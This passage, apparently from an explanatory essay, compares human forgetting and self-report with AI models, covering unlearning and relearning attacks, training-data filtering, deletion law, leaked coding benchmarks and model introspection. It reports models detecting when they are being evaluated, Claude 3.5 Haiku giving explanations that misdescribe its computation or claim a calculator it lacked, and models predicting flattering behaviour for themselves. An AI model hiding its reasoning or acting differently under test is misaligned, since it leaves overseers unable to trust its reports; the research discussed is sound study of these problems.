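Newer methods do better on particular measures, but none has solved the general problem. In a 2025 review, O'Brien and colleagues describe unlearning as vulnerable to attack, prone to side effects and hard to evaluate. They report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, could consistently undo existing defenses against tampering.

One response is to remove only a model's ability to recite a text, while keeping its knowledge of what the text says. *Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) aims to do this by changing the model's prediction for about one token in six and training the other predictions to stay the same. In a test on ten articles that the models had memorized almost perfectly, the longest match with the original fell from more than 360 words to four or five. Scores on general tests stayed within 1% of their earlier level. The resulting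 model resembles a reader who knows the story but can't recite it. However, Russinovich and Salem designed the method for ordinary use and say that a determined attacker might still extract the text.

In 2026, researchers are still working on the weaknesses that Lynch and colleagues found. *RA$^2$* (2026) aims to protect knowledge close to what a developer wants to remove, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) aims to stop the removed knowledge from returning. *TULIP* (2026), which proposes another method, cites a position paper arguing that people overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models.

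### How people forget

People also keep traces of things they seem to have forgotten. In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported experiments in which he was the only subject. He learned lists of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then learned them again. He measured what was left of the memory by the time he saved:

savings = (first learning time − relearning time) / first learning time.

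If a list took 1,000 seconds to learn the first time and 660 to relearn, the savings were 34%. Ebbinghaus found roughly that much after a day, and still about 21% after a month. In 1978 the psychologist Thomas Nelson found savings even for items that people could no longer recognize.

The same measure would be useful for unlearning. Suppose a model trained without the books needs 1,000 steps to reach a given score on them, and the unlearned model needs 100. The savings are 90%, so most of what supported the answers is still there. If both need 1,000 steps, the savings are zero. Lynch and colleagues showed that knowledge returned with retraining, but they could not calculate the savings because they had no model trained without the books to compare against.

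Psychologists have also studied what happens when they tell people to forget. In one version, people learn a list of words, are told to forget it because it was only practice, and then learn a second list. Later they recall fewer words from the first list than people who were told to remember both, but they usually recognize about as many. Similarly, the altered Llama 2 wrote much less about Harry Potter but could still choose the right answers to questions about him.

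In another version, an instruction to remember or forget follows each word. People later recall and recognize fewer of the "forget" words, probably because they stop rehearsing a word once they are told to forget it. Stopping rehearsal is closer to leaving a text out of training than to removing it afterwards. When the psychologist Colin MacLeod offered people 50 cents for each additional "forget" word, they recalled hardly any more, so they were not just pretending to forget. GPT-4, by contrast, could have described Harry Potter as soon as Shostack withdrew the instruction.

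Both people and models, therefore, can relearn material faster than its apparent loss would suggest, and both can recognize answers they no longer produce. But the word "forget" suggests a closer likeness. People forget as time passes, while a model's weights don't change with time alone. Eldan and Russinovich also trained Llama 2 to give new answers to old prompts, rather than instructing it to forget. This deliberate interference is more like the experiment in which people learned new adjectives for the same nonsense syllables. It needed the full text of the books to work.

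### Leaving the material out

A developer can avoid having to make a model forget something by leaving it out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a classifier late in training to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged.

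The researchers measured knowledge with questions about related biology that was not dangerous. The multiple-choice version was a poor test at first, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. On a harder version, in which the models could not compare the answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general abilities.

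The filtered models also resisted later training on the missing subject through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as safeguards added after pretraining had lasted. Those safeguards weakened even when the later training had nothing to do with biology, as we would expect if they suppressed knowledge that was still in the weights.

But the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone put it in their context. Combining the filter with a safeguard added after training made this harder, though no combination withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false biology, but this did not help and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the models learned enough about the subject's style to guess better.

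### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Leaving material out worked much less well for hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said that it would publish the model's weights by 4 November for anyone to download. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the reinforcement learning tasks, but kept general coding. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of a test on real software flaws:

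| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removed material | 81.0% |
| Version of K3.1 Pro trained with it | 90.5% |

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19% of tasks. But the model without the material still gained 47.7 percentage points over K3, about five-sixths of the 57.2 points gained with it.

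*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had not set out to train a model to hack. The company traced the ability to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. The result after the cuts suggests that much of the ability also came from ordinary programming. Someone who can read a large program, work out why it fails and test a repair already has many of the skills needed to exploit a flaw in it.

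The comparison is limited because the material was removed only from the later stages of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about hacking. The test therefore can't show how well a model would do if its developer had filtered everything from the start. The filter may also have missed some relevant text.

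Even so, filtering is likely to work better on some subjects than on others. If the result of a laboratory experiment appears in only a few papers, a model that never sees those papers can't work it out from general knowledge. But a model can work out how to exploit a flaw in a program if it understands the program well enough. A safety inspector who finds no hacking manuals in the training data should still test whether the model can hack. Moonshot's comparison of two versions is more useful than a list of deleted files, because it measures what the deletion achieved.

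### Orders to forget

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act give people a right to have companies delete data about them, with some exceptions. Deleting a person's record from a database is fairly simple because the record is stored in its own place. Training a model mixes the effects of all the training sentences together in its weights, so one person's data has no separate place there.

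An order to make a model forget one person therefore assumes that her data can be separated from everything else, which is partly true. Unlearning changed Llama 2's answers about Harry Potter far more than its general abilities, and Obliviate separated the wording of a text from much of its content. But the damage to knowledge of English mythology shows that unlearning can harm related knowledge, and a model may have learned the same fact about a person from somebody else's web page.

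Developers can plan for deletion by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers. With 20 equal parts, deleting one person's record from a single part would mean retraining only one of the 20 models. This removes the record's influence, but each model learns from less data. Russinovich and Salem also cite research showing that someone who has the models from before and after a deletion may be able to infer what the developer deleted.

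Regulators can also order a company to delete the whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete models it had built with users' photos. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that authorities could order the deletion of a model developed with unlawfully processed personal data. Deleting the model avoids having to separate one memory from another, but it would be drastic if a large model had memorized one person's address.

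A judge may tell jurors to disregard evidence they should not have heard, but no court expects them to forget it. Experiments with mock juries have found that such evidence often still affects their verdicts. Suppressing information in a model without erasing it may likewise be acceptable if the aim is to stop a chatbot from giving out an address and the model runs only on the company's own servers, where the company can watch for leaks and fix them. Suppression is a poor remedy for a model with public weights, because other people can retrain the model and the company can't change copies they have already downloaded.

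An order to make a model forget something should specify what the model must no longer do and how the company must test for that. If the order requires removal, the test should measure how quickly the model relearns the material and, where possible, compare that with how quickly a model that never trained on it learns it.

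## A coding exam and a sum: what a model's answers show about its learning

A teacher who wants to know what a pupil has learned can set her an exam or ask her how she got an answer. Developers and inspectors use both methods on models. Each works on people for reasons that may not hold for a neural network.

### A coding exam with leaked questions

For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was a standard exam for AI programmers. Each of its 500 problems was based on a fault that a user had reported in one of 12 public software projects and a programmer had repaired. The model received the report and the unrepaired code and had to write its own repair. It solved the problem if the repaired program passed tests hidden from the model.

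OpenAI published the SWE-bench Verified coding exam but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. One was faulty marking. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned. The flawed problems make up 16% of the exam, so a model without inside information could hardly score above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

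The other reason was that models had inside information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an option called "edit_only", which the problem did not ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the option and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem's wording for some problems, and Gemini did so for one problem when given only its ID. OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 problems each model remembered, so we can't work out how much of any score came from memory.

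OpenAI recommended a newer exam, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. If that estimate is right, models must have passed some of the broken tasks. Lax marking may partly explain this, since reviewers found that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was tests that an incomplete repair could pass.

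### Why an exam certifies a person

An exam is a small sample of the questions an examiner could have asked. Suppose an examiner draws 20 questions at random from 10,000. A student who understands nothing but has memorized 500 answers can expect to get one question right. To expect 16, she would have to memorize 8,000 answers, and learning the subject would be easier. A high mark is therefore good evidence of competence, unless she saw the questions beforehand.

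A model may have seen all 10,000 questions with their answers, and memorizing them need not be harder for it than learning the subject. If *m* is the share of the questions it has memorized and *s* is its success rate on the rest, then

score = *m* + (1 − *m*)*s*.

A model could score 65% on a coding exam by solving 65% of the problems without having memorized any. Another could get the same score by having memorized 30% of them and solving half of the rest. The first model would be much more useful to an employer with new work, because it can solve more of the problems it hasn't seen.

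Exams also work on people because examiners know from long experience which abilities go together. Someone who can list a drug's side effects when given its name can often name the drug when given its side effects, but GPT-3 could almost never reverse the invented facts it had learned. Even a score that isn't inflated therefore supports a narrower conclusion about a model than about a person.

Candidates may also behave differently in an exam than at work, and models can often detect when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

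### Separating recall from skill

The most direct solution is to write new problems, which no model can have memorized. If the new problems are as hard as the old ones, the score on them is *s*, and the memorized share of the old exam is

*m* = (old score − new score) / (1 − new score).

For a model that scores 65% on the old exam and 50% on the new one, this gives 30%. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on the new problems, but the strongest models dropped little or not at all. Exposure to the public problems had inflated some scores, but most of the models' skill was real.

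OpenAI now favours problems that experts write privately, but these are expensive and stop being new once they get into training data. A cheaper method is to alter an old problem. A model that has memorized the answer to 36 + 59 but can't add will fail if the examiner changes 59 to 58.

Changing only the wording is less effective, because a model can memorize how a solution works without memorizing its text. Meeus and colleagues compared functions by what they did instead of how they were written, and a text comparison would have missed over 90% of the matches they found.

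A close match between a model's answer and its training material doesn't always mean that the model memorized the material. After further training on a collection of Python code, the open model OLMo-3-32B reproduced 1.6% of the tested functions almost exactly, but it had already reproduced 1.2% before that training. It may have learned similar code earlier, or the functions may have been so conventional that any competent programmer would have written them the same way. Only a comparison with a model that had not seen the material can show how many of the matches are due to training on it.

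### How a model added 36 and 59

An exam shows whether an answer is right but not how the candidate reached it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model added 36 and 59. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity they could interpret, and tested the effects of changing them.

1. Some features responded to the approximate size of the two numbers and led to an estimate that the sum was near 92.
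2. At the same time, other features responded to the last digits, 6 and 9. They worked like an entry in a memorized addition table and indicated that the sum ended in 5.
3. The model combined the two results, which gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, which is the method that schools teach. The researchers, however, had found no sign of carrying.

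The model's method was still a real skill. The features for 6 and 9 were also active in texts where nobody had asked for a sum. In a list of academic references, they helped the model predict a journal's year of publication from its volume number, which requires adding that number to the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced these features with the ones for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence of generalization, because the model used the same addition in very different settings.

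The researchers suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating people's descriptions of carrying in its training text, and nothing forced the explanation to match the method it used to add. The explanation correctly proves that 36 + 59 is 95, but it misdescribes how the model got that answer.

Teachers ask pupils to show their working because the written steps are usually the ones the pupil used. A model's written steps can also contribute to its answer, since they become part of the context. The same researchers found that the steps Haiku wrote for the square root of 0.64 matched its internal computation. But for the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. And when the user suggested an answer to a similar problem, the model chose steps that would lead to that answer.

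### People who misreport their reasons

People also give explanations that don't match the causes of their behaviour. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one of the experiments, described in the essay *The limits of introspection*, shoppers comparing a row of clothing chose the rightmost article four times as often as the leftmost, whichever article was there. They explained their choices by the qualities of the fabric, and nobody mentioned position.

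Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their own behaviour with general theories of what usually causes such behaviour. Good fabric is a normal reason to choose clothes, so a stranger might well have given the same explanation. Haiku similarly gave a standard explanation for that kind of task when it described carrying.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics who cite this experiment are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to report. A shopper might correctly report that the right-hand fabric seemed finer to her and be wrong only about why. If that is what happened, the shoppers did better than Haiku, whose explanation described steps that the researchers could not find.

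### When a model describes itself correctly

To check a model's description of itself, researchers need to know the right answer, and one way to know it is to put it there. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between apartments. The options differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the character preferred the option with the higher total

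Σ *ωᵢoᵢ*,

where *oᵢ* is the option's value on an attribute and *ωᵢ* is a random weight between −100 and 100. If ceiling height has a weight of 80 and floor area has a weight of −20, Macbeth will take a small apartment with high ceilings over a large one with low ceilings.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,000 such choices without stating the weights. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it weighed each attribute when choosing for a character. It could not guess the weights from common sense, because they were random, or infer them from its own choices, because it had made none in that conversation. Its reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights its actual choices implied, accounting for about 29% of the variation. After further training on accurate reports for half of the characters, the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74.

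Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, fine-tuned models to take risks, to write insecure code, or to play a game in which the model must get the user to say a secret word. They then asked the models about their own behaviour. The models described their risk-taking correctly every time and their insecure code 85% of the time. They described their behaviour in the word game correctly 56% or 66% of the time, depending on the secret word.

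The researchers could produce nearly the same results by adding one fixed vector to a model's internal activity. A push towards "risk" could make a model both choose gambles and answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. The answer would be accurate, but the model would not have examined anything. Plunkett's result is harder to explain this way because the model had to report five numbers for each of 100 characters. Still, the model may have stored a description of each character during training and repeated it, without observing how it made its choices.

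Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can report what is happening inside them at the time.

1. He recorded a model's internal activity when someone asked it about a word, such as "dust", and subtracted the average activity for other words. The result was a vector for dust.
2. He told the model that he might inject a thought into it, and asked whether it detected one.
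3. He added the vector to the model's activity while it answered.
4. He counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word and then identified the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings. The same vectors did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, which is evidence against a general bias toward saying yes. Some of its failures were strange. With the vector for "ocean", for example, it denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

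These experiments all plant something in the model, but Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models about behaviour they already had, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer if the user objected. The models predicted poorly even when they could read the exact test questions. Their predictions were no worse when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself. Other models' predictions about themselves even matched a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did.

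| What the model reported | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weights behind its choices (Plunkett and colleagues) | Correlation of 0.54 | 0.10 for GPT-4o without the fine-tuning |
| Its insecure code (Bozoukov and colleagues) | 85% correct | At most 22% with a vector from training on risk |
| An injected concept (Lindsey) | About 20% detected and named | No false alarms in 100 trials |
| Its usual behaviour (Blandfort and Pawar) | Correlation of 0.24 | 0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |

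The last row closely fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory. The models seem to apply a general theory of how AI assistants behave, with a bias in their own favour, since they predicted less harmful behaviour when the question was about them. The largest models in the study were no better at identifying what was particular to them.

The injection results have held up in other models, but what they mean is less clear. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 27B detected injected concepts in 38.2% of trials, with no false alarms. It detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and missed 63 every time. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), the model Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of injected concepts but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials.

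In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that models may only be detecting that something is unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but nobody altered its internal activity. Four open models often reported an injection in these trials too, even when told to distinguish the two cases. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large, and be right most of the time without any insight into itself. They could not test Lindsey's Claude models, which might do better.

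An inspector can therefore use a model's account of itself to get ideas about what to test. But to find out whether the model gives in to pressure, the inspector will learn more by putting it under pressure than by asking it.

### Where a fact came from

People often remember a fact but are wrong about where they learned it. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) gives the example of someone who remembers hearing a piece of trivia from a friend but actually read it in a newspaper. George Harrison had to pay damages after a court found that he had unconsciously copied "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord". People who "remember" hearing "sleep" in a word list that didn't include it have mistaken their own association for something they heard. Still, people usually have some evidence of where a memory came from, such as a voice or a place they recall with it.

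Ordinary training changes a model's weights without recording which document changed them or when. A model can identify "muggle" as a word from Harry Potter because that fact appears in many texts. Similarly, a person can know that a line comes from *Hamlet* without remembering when she first heard it. If a chatbot says it read something in a particular article, it may only be naming a likely source.

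The weights can nevertheless contain traces of when a model learned something. In 2025, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a small Llama model on six similar sets of facts, one after another. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity could distinguish facts learned early from those learned late with about 90% accuracy. After some extra training, the model could report the stage at which it had learned a fact with about 80% accuracy. Without special training, people in Holton's plant experiment could usually say which half of the session a plant came from, but the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

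Models can also mistake somebody else's words for their own. Lindsey put the irrelevant word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation and asked about it. Claude normally called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into Claude's activity before the word appeared, Claude accepted it as intentional. People in the experiment on unusual uses for objects were also more willing to claim another person's idea after they had worked on it. In both cases, the mistake may happen because some of the learner's own processing matches what the other person contributed.

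None of this would help a publisher find out which copy of a novel a model had learned from. The developer would have to search the training data, because the model may have learned the same sentence from a hundred web pages.

### Confabulating and guessing

Researchers often compare a model's false statements to confabulation, in which people fill gaps in their memory with invented events without intending to deceive anyone. Healthy adults and children do this, as well as neurological patients. The comparison fits Haiku's story about carrying, a plausible account that filled a gap in what the model could report.

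Bernecker argues that a confabulated statement can be true, because its defining feature is that it doesn't depend in the right way on an earlier experience or belief. For example, a patient who has forgotten his age may state it correctly by luck. Researchers can test for a similar dependence in a model. If the model would give the same birthday for a person after training without any of the pages that mention it, the answer did not come from those pages, even if it is right. But the comparison can't predict when a model will invent something, and it may wrongly suggest that the model is damaged.

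Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech proposed a different comparison in 2025, with a student who guesses in an exam. When they asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a mistake. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

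*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a mistake costs three points, and a guess with an even chance of being right has an expected score of −1.

This comparison is more useful because it predicts where a model will make mistakes and suggests a remedy. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from others. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say it doesn't know, but not if the scoring rewards guesses.

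A student who guesses usually knows that she is guessing, though, and it is less clear whether a model does. The Anthropic researchers found that features for "can't answer" are active in Haiku by default, and that features for familiar names suppress them. The model did not recognize the name Michael Batkin, and when asked which sport he plays, it said it could not confirm an answer. When the researchers artificially activated the features for known answers, it named a sport. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he did not write, probably because it recognized his name but did not know his papers. Singh and colleagues cite research showing a similar mistake in people, who may judge whether they will remember something by how familiar it seems.

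Penalties for wrong answers should therefore reduce invented birthdays and papers, at least if training can make the model's confidence better match its accuracy. They would not correct its false explanation of how it added 36 and 59, because a grader would have to know how the model actually did the sum, and the Anthropic researchers had to look inside the model to find that out.
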